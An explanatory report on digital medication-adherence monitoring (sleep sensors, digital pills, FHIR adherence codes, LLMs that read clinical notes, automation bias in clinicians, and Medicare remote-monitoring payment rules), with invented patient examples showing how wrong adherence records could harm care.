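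Depression changes sleep, so the model may partly be detecting the illness. If so, a patient who stopped treatment and remained depressed could still look like someone taking the drug. Mirzazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of the drug from those of depression. Scores rose with the prescribed dose, which suggests a drug effect, although people with more severe depression may also get higher doses.

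Better evidence comes from following the same person before and after a change in treatment. The researchers show four such cases from the MIT data: two people who started a drug, one who stopped sertraline and one who took fluoxetine irregularly. The scores followed these changes but often took several weeks to settle. The model might therefore detect that someone has stopped treatment, but it is unlikely to show whether they took yesterday's pill.

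Suppose a clinic uses the model for 100 patients with an SSRI prescription, 80 of whom still take it. If the model correctly classifies 83% of both groups, it will classify about 30 patients as having stopped, and nearly half of them will still be taking the drug. It will also miss about three of the 20 who have stopped. It could miss more in practice, because the 83% figure for non-users is based mostly on people who were not recent patients.

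The result is also just a yes or no, and doesn't include the dose or the time of day. A patient who halves their dose because of side effects may still count as taking the drug. Someone whose doctor has switched them from sertraline to bupropion will probably look as if they have stopped. Even a correct warning doesn't show whether the patient stopped because of cost, stigma, side effects or a belief that the drug wasn't working, so a doctor still has to ask.

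Dina Katabi, one of the researchers, co-founded Emerald Innovations, the company behind the radio sensor. An independent study should next follow patients as they start and stop treatment and check the model against drug levels in their blood.

### Would earlier warnings prevent relapse?

The argument for monitoring is that a lapse in treatment can do serious harm. The European Medicines Agency cites research that links non-adherence to a three- to fivefold higher risk of psychotic relapse. Mirzazadeh and colleagues cite a study of 2.4 million American patients in which those who stopped an antidepressant early had 61% higher odds of attempting suicide. If a doctor knew about a lapse within days, a phone call might prevent a hospital admission.

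Monitoring could also help patients who do take their medicine. A doctor who knows that a patient has taken every tablet and is still unwell can consider a different drug instead of suspecting missed doses. In the first MyCite trial, 79% of the 53 patients who answered a questionnaire at eight weeks found the system at least somewhat helpful in discussions with their doctor. The clinicians were less enthusiastic, and just over half of their responses were neutral on whether it helped them adjust treatment.

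None of this shows that earlier warnings prevent relapse. Some patients stop their medicine because they are already becoming ill, so the lapse may be an early symptom as well as a cause. A warning is also useful only if someone reads it. Otsuka's *Abilify Mycite Consumer Terms of Use* (2024) tells patients not to expect their doctor, relatives or friends to look at the data, and says these people cannot see it in real time.

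Aripiprazole also comes as an injection that lasts four weeks and needs no tracking, because the clinic knows at once if a patient misses the appointment. For someone who often forgets tablets and doesn't mind needles, the injection seems a better choice than a sensor that records missed doses.

### Consent when the patient has psychosis

People with psychosis may believe that others are watching or poisoning them, and a tablet that reports to a doctor could make such fears worse. The European Medicines Agency raised this concern with Otsuka and Proteus in 2012 and suggested testing whether a larger group would accept the device. Eight years later, its assessors found that Otsuka's application neither addressed nor discussed the concern.

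Symptom scores did not change meaningfully over eight weeks in the first MyCite trial, but this offers limited reassurance. The trial had no comparison group, most patients were mildly ill, and it excluded people with a paranoid personality disorder. All the patients had also agreed to use the system, so the trial provides little evidence about patients who would find it frightening.

The agency's safety committee thought MyCite should be used only by patients who could use the app and were unlikely to have problems trusting their carers and doctors. This limit is sensible, but it excludes many of the people whose lapses worry doctors most. The agency also warned that asking a patient to accept monitoring could damage trust in the psychiatrist and even lead the patient to stop treatment.

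Patients formally control who sees their data. The Carlat Report says that doctors need signed consent, and Otsuka's *Abilify Mycite Patient Terms of Use* tells clinicians to respect a patient's decision to limit sharing or end a clinician's access. But it may be hard for patients to refuse a parent they live with and depend on for housing, or a doctor who can arrange a hospital admission, and disconnecting someone can itself arouse suspicion.

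Insurers could also add pressure by paying for treatment only when the digital record showed more than 90% of doses. Under that rule, only 16% of patients in the second MyCite trial would have qualified. Most of the others had taken enough tablets, according to the trial's records, and could have lost their cover because of a loose patch or a failed phone connection.

### Monitoring that needs no daily act

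A patient who no longer wants MyCite can take off the patch. The sleep sensor sits in the bedroom like a Wi-Fi router and sends each night's result to a website for the doctor, without the patient having to do anything. Mirzazadeh and colleagues present this as an advantage because depression can reduce the motivation to use an app every day. The experience with DOT Diary supports their argument. Its record became less accurate because men tired of filming their pills, and a passive sensor would avoid that problem.

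But using an app every day also gives a patient a regular chance to stop. With a passive sensor, a patient could sign once and be monitored for hundreds of nights, including nights when they have forgotten about the sensor or become too ill to reconsider. A clinic could reduce this problem by asking for consent again every few months and making the sensor easy to switch off. It would also need to agree in advance that a night without data doesn't count as a missed dose.

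Breathing data can also reveal things it was not collected to study. Five of the six datasets came from existing sleep studies that were not designed to detect antidepressant use. The researchers used anonymised records from ethically approved studies, but some consumer wearables also record breathing. A company that holds those recordings might be able to look for antidepressant use without asking customers for anything new.

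Such a model would wrongly flag many people as taking an antidepressant. Suppose an insurer ran it on 1,000 customers, 100 of whom took one. If it correctly classified 83% of users and 83% of non-users, it would flag 236 people, 153 of them wrongly.

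## Adherence data in the electronic health record and the clinician who checks it

A doctor may find an adherence result in a patient's electronic health record (EHR), the digital chart kept by a clinic or hospital, months after an app or sensor produced it. Clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians recommendations about a particular patient, can also use the result. An error that might otherwise have led only to an unnecessary phone call can then change the patient's treatment.

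### A third drug for a patient who skips the first two

Ruth, an invented patient, is 68 and is prescribed one daily tablet that combines two blood-pressure drugs. Over 50 days she takes 30 tablets, or 60%, and uses a phone app to film herself taking each one. On 16 of the other 20 days she presses the app's button to report a dose, because she means to take the tablet later or wants the reminders to stop. The app counts 46 doses out of 50 and reports 92% adherence.

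Her chart therefore lists her as adherent. Her systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, is 147, and her clinic's target is below 140. When a patient reliably takes two drugs and her pressure is still too high, doctors ordinarily add a third. The CDS software suggests one, and her doctor agrees.

Suppose Ruth's blood pressure would be 165 without treatment, each drug lowers it by 15 if she takes every dose, and the effect shrinks in proportion to the doses she skips. The effects of real drugs don't add up this neatly, but the arithmetic illustrates the consequences of the error.

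| | Two drugs | Three drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth takes 60% of doses** | 147 | 138 |
| **Ruth takes every dose** | 135 | 120 |

The third drug brings her to 138, which looks like a success, so nobody has a reason to question the app. Taking the first two drugs every day would have worked slightly better.

A few months later, Ruth goes into hospital with a severe stomach infection. Nurses give her all three drugs every day, which by itself would lower her blood pressure to 120. The fluid she has lost lowers it by another 25, to 95, and she faints on the way to the bathroom. The hospital doctor, whose copy of the chart lists her as adherent, assumes her body is used to these doses and looks for another cause.

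Research supports the early steps of this example better than the last one. *Association between Medication Non-Adherence and Increases in Hypertension and Type 2 Diabetes*, a study of American prescription data, found that patients who did not take their medicines as prescribed had their doses increased and new types of drug added more often than patients who did. The likely reason is that their readings stay high, and the doctor sees the readings but not the missed doses. The researchers warn that such patients could suffer serious side effects if they started taking everything prescribed. They infer this from prescribing patterns, so it is unclear how often patients like Ruth come to harm.

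Patients often don't tell their doctors about missed doses. In *Biochemical Screening for Nonadherence Is Associated With Blood Pressure Reduction*, urine tests classed 73 of 238 British patients with high blood pressure as non-adherent. None of the 73 had admitted it before the test. They had higher blood pressure than the other patients at their first appointment, but by the last one the difference was no longer statistically significant. The tests may have led to franker conversations, but unusually high readings also tend to fall when measured again.

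Doctors' judgement is not a good substitute for a monitor. *Physician assessments of medication adherence and decisions to intensify medications* examined how often doctors recognised poor adherence in diabetic patients with raised blood pressure, and its subtitle describes the result as "still no better than a coin toss". So deleting the app would not make Ruth safe. But a doctor who is unsure might ask about missed tablets before adding a drug, and an entry listing her as adherent removes the reason to ask.

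### A needed drug withheld

Now suppose Ruth takes 48 of her 50 tablets but films only 30, because her phone is often charging in another room. The app reports 60%, and her chart lists her as non-adherent. In this version, her blood pressure would be 180 without treatment, and it is still about 151 when she takes nearly every dose of two drugs. A third drug would bring it to about 137.

The software recommends counselling instead of a third drug. The patient's doctor spends the appointment talking about pill organisers. At the next visit the reading is the same, the app's adherence figure is still low, and the doctor repeats the advice. The app is under-reporting her doses, as DOT Diary did.

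Waiting is sensible if the patient really is skipping doses, so a wrong entry can easily persuade a clinician to wait. The American prescription study cites earlier research on people with newly diagnosed diabetes at a large health maintenance organisation, an insurer that also provides care. That research found that non-adherent patients with high blood sugar were less likely than others to get a higher dose or another drug. The American study's researchers think low prescription costs may explain why their own result differed. Another possibility is that doctors at such an organisation had better access to refill records and acted on them.

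The harm in this version is harder to notice because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. If Ruth has a stroke five years later, few people would connect it to a flat phone battery. Her doctor may also trust the app's record over her own account. If she starts pressing the button every day to avoid another lecture, the app will go from under-reporting her doses to over-reporting them as soon as she misses a tablet.

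### How a percentage becomes a code

Many health systems exchange data using FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard written by the organisation HL7. It has separate types of record for a prescription, a pharmacy's supply of the medicine, a dose that someone gave the patient, and a more general statement that the patient takes a drug. HL7's *Resource MedicationStatement* says a statement may come from a patient's memory or the label on a bottle, while an administration record contains details from the person who gave the dose. Ruth's hospital nurses would create administration records, but the app's result would fit better in a statement. A medication list built from both might show only the drug and its dose, not where the information came from.

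HL7's MedicationStatement has an adherence field with one required code and an optional reason. *MedicationStatement Adherence Codes* (2026) contains 11 codes, including "taking as directed", "taking not as directed", "stopped as directed" and "unknown". It doesn't define what percentage of doses counts as "as directed", so two companies with different cut-offs could give the same patient different codes.

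Most of what a doctor would need to judge Ruth's result can disappear at this point.

| In the app's log | In the coded entry |
|---|---|
| 46 of 50 doses counted as taken | "Taking as directed" |
| 30 doses on camera and 16 reported with a button | No field |
| The 50 days that the result covers | Optional |
| A phone app as the source | Optional, and the field accepts a person or organisation but not a device |
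| How often the app is wrong | No field |

HL7 states that each adherence entry applies only to the period given in the record. But the period is optional, and if it is left out, a result from one good month can look like a lasting description of the patient.

American systems use an older release of FHIR, to which HL7's *US Core Medication Adherence Extension* adds an adherence field. The field requires a code and the date of the report, but the source is optional. One standard code covers everyone who takes the medicine but not as directed, and HL7's example is a patient who occasionally forgets or takes two pills instead of three. Someone who misses one tablet a month would get the same code as someone who takes 60% of their tablets.

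HL7 designed the American adherence field for reports from patients or people speaking on their behalf. In HL7's *MedicationRequest Self Tylenol Example*, the entry for a fictional woman lists her adherence as "partial non-compliance" and the source as "Spouse". A doctor can judge how much a spouse is likely to know. But if an app's result arrives with the same code and no source, the doctor cannot tell that software produced it.

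Busy staff are unlikely to fill in a long form, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the field simple. The working note *Med Adherence Extension Proposed Updates* lists simplicity as a design goal and reports that two major EHR vendors preferred using a code for the type of informant over linking to a particular person. But an app can fill in a longer form automatically. FHIR also lets a statement link to the data behind it, so a company could store the 92% and the dose log separately and attach both, though the receiving hospital would still have to display them.

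The draft of HL7's *Resource MedicationStatement* for FHIR's upcoming sixth release allows a device to be listed as an entry's source or author, which should make it easier to tell where the data came from. Both fields remain optional, and the adherence part still has no field for a percentage or a margin of error.

The code also doesn't show how common non-adherence is at the clinic it came from, which affects how often "as directed" is wrong. With DOT Diary's error rates, about 4% of patients coded "as directed" would be non-adherent at a clinic where 10% of all patients are non-adherent, compared with 27% at a clinic where half are. Doctors at a hospital that receives patients from both clinics would see the same code for both groups.

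From January 2025, US rules required certified EHR software that offered a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for and how well it performed. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that a rule finalised in October 2026 drops the requirement.

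The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, says the changes will give developers more time to work on healthcare providers' needs and encourage competition. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the rule to take effect around the end of the year. Under the old requirement, Ruth's doctor could have looked up how the tool that suggested a third drug worked, if her EHR vendor had supplied it. But the attributes would not necessarily have shown how a separate phone app arrived at 92%.

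### Language models that read clinical notes

Doctors often write about missed doses in free text, such as "stopped the water tablet because of cramps". Researchers are using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn such sentences into data. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify why a patient stopped a drug and whether the patient or the clinician made the decision.

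That second question matters because FHIR has separate codes for "stopped as directed" and "stopped not as directed". Suppose Ruth's doctor tells her to pause her tablets for a week because she feels dizzy. A model that detects the gap but not who decided on it would make her look non-adherent even though she followed instructions. A model could find nearly every discontinued drug and still make this mistake often, so one overall accuracy figure would not be enough to judge it.

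Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, use a model to sort messages from people with HIV by what makes treatment difficult and how urgent the risk is. An error could delay a reply to someone about to run out of medicine. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, cover mental health notes and name variable output formats, limited reproducibility and inconsistent evaluation as obstacles to clinical use. Until researchers agree on how to evaluate these models, a clinic would be wise to test one on its own notes and count wrong reasons and wrong decision-makers separately from missed drugs.

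A model that reads notes more accurately also can't recover information that nobody wrote down. None of the 73 non-adherent patients in the British urine study had admitted missing doses, so even a perfect model would have found no admission in their earlier notes. It might instead have found a doctor's remark that the patient was taking the tablets.

Copying makes this worse. Suppose Ruth's doctor types "good adherence, 92%" into a note after looking at the app, and a language model later extracts "adherent" from the note. Her chart now contains two entries that seem to support each other but come from the same 16 presses of a button. A similar problem could arise when software reconciles medication lists by combining those from a clinic, a pharmacy and a hospital. If the hospital copied its list from the clinic, agreement between the two doesn't show what Ruth takes at home. A model doing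 this work would need to track where each entry came from, which is difficult because the source fields in FHIR are optional.

### Pharmacists checking pills with unreliable help

It is hard to study whether doctors notice wrong adherence entries, because researchers seldom know for certain which tablets a patient took. Pharmacy pill checks are easier to study because researchers know what is in the bottle.

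Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 American pharmacists to compare photographs of filled bottles with a reference picture and accept or reject each one. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition model. Half saw only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, while the other half also saw a chart of the model's confidence. The model is normally right about 98.5% of the time, but the researchers included extra images that it had misread, so its advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 checks.

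| Drug in the bottle and AI advice | Checks per pharmacist | Correct without AI | Correct with advice only | Correct with advice and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI accepts | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The column without AI repeats two overall figures, one for right drugs and one for wrong drugs, which come from a different set of pictures.

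Lester and colleagues found far too small a difference to support their conclusion that showing the model's confidence protects against advice to approve a wrong drug. Only two checks per pharmacist tested this, giving 30 decisions in each group. The percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions with the confidence chart and 23 without it.

The results are more convincing for bottles that the AI rejected. With the confidence chart, pharmacists were better both at rejecting wrong drugs and at overruling the AI when the drug was right. When the AI accepted a bottle, the chart mainly made them more suspicious, and they sent back 5.9% of the right drugs instead of 0.8%.

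The experiment had far more wrong drugs and bad advice than a real pharmacy, which makes the overall benefit hard to judge. Suppose 150 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong drug, the AI is right 98.5% of the time, and pharmacists respond as they did in the study.

| Per 10,000 bottles | Without AI | Advice only | Advice and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs that pharmacists accept | 28 | 13 | 6 |
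| Right drugs that pharmacists reject | 532 | 105 | 593 |

With the confidence chart, pharmacists would stop six or seven more wrong drugs and unnecessarily reject nearly 490 more correct ones. That seems worthwhile in a pharmacy, where rechecking a bottle takes little time and the wrong drug can be dangerous. It would be less worthwhile for adherence data if each extra false alarm meant a phone call or awkward conversation with a patient who had done nothing wrong. Pharmacists who rarely see a wrong drug may also be less alert than those in the study, who knew they were being tested.

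A later study from the same university, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), found that in 93% of the model's mistakes, it confused two pills of the same colour and shape. A tired pharmacist is also most likely to confuse such pills, so a human check may be least useful for the model's most common type of mistake.

The 50 pharmacists in Kim and colleagues' study also learned after every check whether they and the AI had been right. Ruth's doctor gets no such feedback. In the over-reporting example, the doctor sees only a better blood-pressure reading, which makes the wrong entry look correct.

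### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead a clinician to do something wrong or fail to do something necessary. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these commission and omission errors. Ruth's doctor makes both errors in the first example, prescribing a third drug on the software's advice and not asking about missed tablets because the chart showed no problem.

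The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

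Nobody's health depended on the answers, and the researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work. The order of the suggestions is still relevant to adherence monitoring, because a doctor who learned to trust a record like DOT Diary's in the first weeks might keep trusting it after it became less accurate.

People also rely on AI more when its output is hard to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. It describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. A pharmacist can check the AI's output against the pill, and a radiologist can check it against the mammogram, but Ruth's doctor has only a code. To check it, the doctor would need to phone her, test her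 urine or find the app's log.

Training may help reduce automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, more advanced trainees had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The simulation included only 20 trainees, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are less dependable. They sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to the review of the 223-person study.

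Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, published in January 2026, compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, and a few harmful decisions among many ordinary ones would barely change such a comparison.

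### When warnings become background noise

One response to automation bias is to interrupt the doctor whenever an adherence result looks doubtful. Prescribing software already warns doctors about interactions, allergies and doses, and they often dismiss the warnings. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many unhelpful warnings.

False adherence alerts could add to it quickly. With DOT Diary's error rates, a clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of them non-adherent, would get 128 warnings of missed doses, and 63 would concern patients who were taking their medicine. A doctor who phoned the first ten patients and found that five were taking their medicine might reasonably stop phoning, and would then miss most of the 65 patients who were correctly flagged.

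The timing of AI advice may affect how much pharmacists trust the AI. Kim and colleagues compared advice that was on screen from the start with advice that appeared only when it contradicted the pharmacist's decision. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision, trust fell about two points further on a 100-point scale than when similar wrong advice had been visible from the start. The difference is small for one warning but could build up over many. The study reports trust rather than accuracy, so it cannot show whether the pharmacists became worse at catching wrong drugs.

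It is also uncertain whether clinicians should decide first and see the AI's advice afterwards. Kim and colleagues cite one experiment in which this made doctors' diagnoses more accurate and another in which veterinary radiologists did better with the advice from the start. Those radiologists rarely changed their minds once they had decided. For Ruth's doctor, a simpler change might be the most useful. Before suggesting a third drug, the software could display the question "How many tablets did she miss last week?", which would prompt the doctor to ask Ruth instead of checking another screen.

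### Checking before changing the treatment

A urine test has the best evidence for a case like Ruth's, since it has found non-adherence that patients had not mentioned. It can still miss hers, because if the test detects only the last day's tablet and she skips days at random, she would pass one unannounced test 60% of the time and two tests 36% of the time. She would pass more often with a drug that stays in the body longer. One positive test is therefore weak evidence that she takes 92% of her doses, but a test that finds no sign of the drug is a good reason to delay the third drug. In the second version of the example, repeated positive tests would support Ruth's account over the app's record.

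Clinics could also use urine tests to audit the adherence codes in health records. Suppose that one in seven patients coded "as directed" is non-adherent. If a clinic tested 20 patients with that code at random, and the test caught every non-adherent patient, it would find at least one such patient 95% of the time. Checking a sample has already exposed one serious failure in adherence monitoring, when specialists in Shenzhen discovered that health workers had approved every video. Regular audits of adherence codes are still only a proposal.

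None of the pharmacist or radiologist experiments above tested a second reader for doubtful results. Two people looking at the same code would have no more information than one, so a second reader would need the underlying video or dose log. Clinics can provide that only if they keep it and link it to the record.

Hospitals need a separate precaution because a wrong code can harm a patient on the first day of a stay. At admission, a nurse or pharmacist could ask Ruth when she last took each drug and how many doses she usually misses, and explain that an honest answer will prevent an overdose and that nobody will lecture her. If her answer is uncertain, the hospital doctor could restart her drugs one at a time and have a nurse check her blood pressure before each dose.

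## Remote patient monitoring under Medicare: who watches the data

Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays clinics to collect health data from patients at home and have staff respond to the data. Dianne Williams, a patient in rural Georgia, has a cuff that sends her blood pressure to her local doctor and to a remote nurse who phones her once a month. In *Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices* (Zionts, 2026), she says the service encourages her to take her medication. Payment rules largely determine how much of a nurse's time a patient like Williams gets, but they specify little about how soon anyone has to look at a worrying result.

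### Blood pressure and tablets under different codes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays for two kinds of remote monitoring. Physiological monitoring, which it has covered since 2019, records body measurements such as weight, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Therapeutic monitoring, added in 2022, tracks how patients respond to a treatment and whether they follow it.

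Adherence therefore belongs under therapeutic monitoring, but not every adherence device fits. McDermott+'s *CMS proposes sweeping remote monitoring changes following OIG scrutiny* (2026) lists device codes for the respiratory system, for muscles and joints, and for cognitive behavioural therapy. An electronic inhaler fits the respiratory category, but a camera app or bottle cap that tracks blood pressure tablets doesn't clearly fit any of the three. A clinic can charge for Williams's cuff but might struggle to charge for a device that logged her tablets.

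Clinics bill separately for setting up the device and teaching the patient to use it, for supplying the device, and for "treatment management", the time staff spend on the patient's data and care. In 2026, CMS added codes with lower minimums for device supply and treatment management.

| | Earlier minimum | New option from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Data on 16 days out of 30 | Data on 2 to 15 days out of 30 |
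| Treatment management | 20 minutes a month, including a conversation with the patient | 10 minutes a month, including a live conversation with the patient or a carer |

The new device codes make sense for short episodes. A doctor who has just changed a patient's blood pressure drug may want only two weeks of readings, and under the old rule the clinic could not charge for the device.

Two days of data, though, provide very little evidence of adherence on the other 28. The patient may have missed doses on those days, or taken them without using the device, as many men did in the DOT Diary trial. The 16-day minimum at least gave clinics a financial reason to phone a patient whose device had stopped sending data. Now clinics can collect a device payment even if the device sends data on only two days.

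### Forty seconds a day

Twenty minutes of staff time a month works out to 40 seconds a day, and ten minutes to 20 seconds, and that time also has to cover the monthly conversation. Staff in the English tuberculosis trial needed 3.2 minutes to review each video dose, so a nurse working at that pace would use up ten minutes on about three doses. A clinic that wants to check every dose at this level of staffing has to use software for most of the review.

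The minutes are also totaled by month, and there is no deadline for reading an alert. A nurse could open the dashboard on the 30th, spend 20 minutes on the patient's data, phone the patient and meet the time requirement, even if the device had reported a problem on the 2nd. Cadence, a monitoring company with more than 100,000 patients, has advised CMS to require clinical support around the clock, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposal to block third-party vendors will upend remote monitoring services*. That rule would favor a large company over its smaller competitors, but it is sensible for conditions that can become dangerous overnight.

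Some services already respond much faster than Medicare requires. *Careology Shows How Remote Monitoring Works in 4 Very Different “Rooms”* (Caffrey, 2026) describes cancer patients in Cincinnati who go home after immune therapy wearing a patch that sends their temperature every ten minutes. At 100.4 °F (38 °C), the system logs a fever, tells the patient to call and alerts a nurse. Careology, the company behind the system, also sends its most urgent alerts to clinicians' phones, because a nurse on a break may not be watching the dashboard.

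Such a rule is harder to set for missed doses. A fever of 38 °C after this treatment is urgent for every patient, but one missed statin tablet hardly matters, while one missed anticoagulant dose might. Alerting a nurse to every missed tablet would soon cause alert fatigue. Medicare's billing codes don't specify which missed doses need a same-day call, so the clinic has to decide drug by drug.

### Monitoring that clinics billed but did not complete

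The number of Medicare patients with physiological monitoring rose from 55,000 in 2019 to 570,000 in 2022, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024). The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in *Additional oversight of remote patient monitoring in Medicare is needed* that about 43% of these patients had not received all three parts of the service. MedTech Dive gives the breakdown, shown here with a possible innocent explanation for each gap.

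| Missing from the claims | Share of patients | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Education or set-up | 28% | Staff helped the patient but did not bill for it |
| Device | 23% | The clinic had not bought the device, so it could not charge for it |
| Treatment management | 12% | Staff spent less than 20 minutes, or could not reach the patient |

The shares add up to more than 43% because some patients lacked more than one part. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) offers the explanation for missing devices, pointing out that a patient counted as lacking one may still have a working device. The other two explanations are plausible guesses, since a nurse who had spent 15 minutes on a patient in 2022 had no code to bill.

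Missing treatment management is the most worrying gap, because it may mean that a device was sending readings and nobody was acting on them. If 12% applied to all 570,000 patients, that would be about 68,000 people. The number whose readings nobody acted on could be lower, because some clinics looked at the data without billing, or higher, because others may have billed for 20 minutes and overlooked an important reading.

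Medicare's records did not show who had ordered the monitoring, and they held little information on which devices patients used or what the devices measured. The inspector general also left out therapeutic monitoring, as Nixon Peabody's *OIG report recommends increased oversight of Medicare's reimbursement for remote patient monitoring* (2024) notes, so there is no comparable figure for adherence.

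A second report, in 2025, found that payments had grown from $408 million in 2023 to $536 million in 2024, when nearly a million people received monitoring, at roughly $540 per patient. Some practices had billed for an influx of patients in a single month, which McDermott+ reads as a sign of automated enrolment. Others had no prior relationship with their patients, or supplied devices but never billed for managing the patient's treatment. The inspector general had also warned of companies that cold-called older people to sign them up for monitoring they did not need.

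### Whose nurse is it?

In July 2026, CMS proposed paying for remote monitoring only when the practice itself employs the staff who do it. Many clinics now hire outside companies that supply the devices, software and nurses. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) would also require a visit before monitoring starts and limit therapeutic monitoring to patients the practice already knows. The visit could be in person or by video, but the practitioner would have to discuss the monitoring and get the patient's consent.

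The argument for employed staff is that they are more likely to know the patient and can ask the doctor about a reading in person. CMS argued that outsourcing can fragment care and leave the responsible doctor with too little involvement. But specialist companies often run monitoring centres with dedicated staff, which a rural practice with two nurses cannot do. Christopher Adamec, head of an industry group, told Fierce Healthcare that most providers would end their programmes rather than build their own. His members have money at stake, but Caroline Pearson of the non-profit Peterson Center on Healthcare also expected the rule to cut monitoring dramatically and affect rural areas most.

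After these objections, CMS kept the employment requirement but postponed it from January 2027 to 1 January 2029, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*. The delay covers both kinds of monitoring, according to the pharmacists' association NCPA (2026), which had argued that the rule would stop some pharmacists from offering them. Holland & Hart's *Proposed CMS CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Rule Tightens RPM Requirements* (2026) points out that the original proposal didn't define a "direct employee", so a practice that shares a nurse with neighbouring practices could not have been sure whether it complied.

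The requirement would apply to people, not software. A practice could still buy a program that ranks patients by risk, and an employed nurse with 20 seconds a day per patient would mostly see the patients it ranked highest. None of the remote monitoring changes in CMS's July fact sheet addresses how accurate such a program must be. If the aim is for someone competent to notice problems, the cases the program misses matter at least as much as who employs the nurse.

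CMS also asked for comments on replacing its 17 monitoring codes with four. A clinic would get a single monthly payment for the device and treatment management, and only if it had provided both. That would stop clinics from collecting monthly device payments without reviewing any data. But the payment would require at least 20 minutes of staff time a month, twice the minimum that CMS had introduced that same year, and clinics would still have no deadline for reading an alert.

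### A dispenser for someone with memory loss

The trial that UC Davis Health announced in 2026 is testing whether an AI-assisted dispenser helps people with cognitive impairment keep to their medication schedule at home. These patients could benefit greatly from monitoring, but they are also the hardest to monitor safely. In Shenzhen and India, health workers checked doubtful results by phoning the patient. A person with memory loss may sincerely report taking tablets that are still in the machine. They may also forget tablets they took an hour ago, and could take a second dose if a nurse tells them to take the one that seems to be missing.

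Walter, a hypothetical patient, is 79, lives alone and takes tablets at 8 am and 8 pm. A dispenser drops each dose into a cup and logs whether he lifts it. The dispenser in the UC Davis trial may well do more, but this simple one shows where errors can arise.

| What happens | What the log shows | Danger if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Walter lifts the cup and leaves the tablets by the sink | Taken | He goes untreated, or finds them later and takes a double dose |
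| Walter takes tablets from an old packet instead | Missed | A caller tells him to take them again |
| A relative loads the wrong tablets | Taken | He takes the wrong drug every day |
| The internet connection fails | Nothing | Nobody knows whether he is taking anything |

A camera that followed the cup to Walter's mouth would help with the first problem. It would not help with the second if he took the old tablets in another room, and it would catch the third only if it could also recognise the tablets. It might do that less reliably in a dim kitchen at 8 pm than in daylight at 8 am.

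The failed connection needs a different solution, because an offline dispenser cannot report its own failure. The company's server has to detect it. The dispenser could, for example, send a short signal every hour, and the server could raise an alarm after several signals in a row fail to arrive. The alarm should be labelled "no contact" rather than "missed dose", so that staff check on the machine and on Walter instead of telling him to take his tablets.

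Even dispensers that work well could keep a clinic busy. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients like Walter, who are due 12,000 doses a month in total. The patients miss 3% of these doses. The dispensers report every missed dose, but they also wrongly report 2% of the taken doses as missed.

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Doses really missed | 360 |
| False reports of missed doses | 233 |
| Total alerts | 593 |
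| Staff time at 3 minutes per alert | 30 hours |
| Staff time at Medicare's 10-minute minimum | 33 hours |

Handling the alerts alone would take nearly all the staff time needed to bill for the 200 patients, and about two in five alerts would be false. Half the doses are due at 8 pm, when most clinics are closed. If Walter misses his tablets on a Friday evening and the clinic next checks the dashboard at 8 am on Monday, 60 hours have passed and four more doses have come due in between.

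A relative could get the alert instead. Careology's app already lets cancer patients invite family members, who can see whether the patient has taken the morning's medicines. This is probably the quickest option for many families, but it gives unpaid night duty to a relative who may be asleep, at work or on a plane. The clinic would need to name a second person and agree with the family what to do if neither answers. For a few drugs, such as anticoagulants, it might need to pay for night cover.

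Official reports of device faults would not reveal many of these problems. The FDA publishes recalls and reports of device malfunctions and injuries, but a problem appears in these records only if someone connects it with the device. If Walter has a stroke after three days without his tablets, the hospital may never learn that his internet router had failed.

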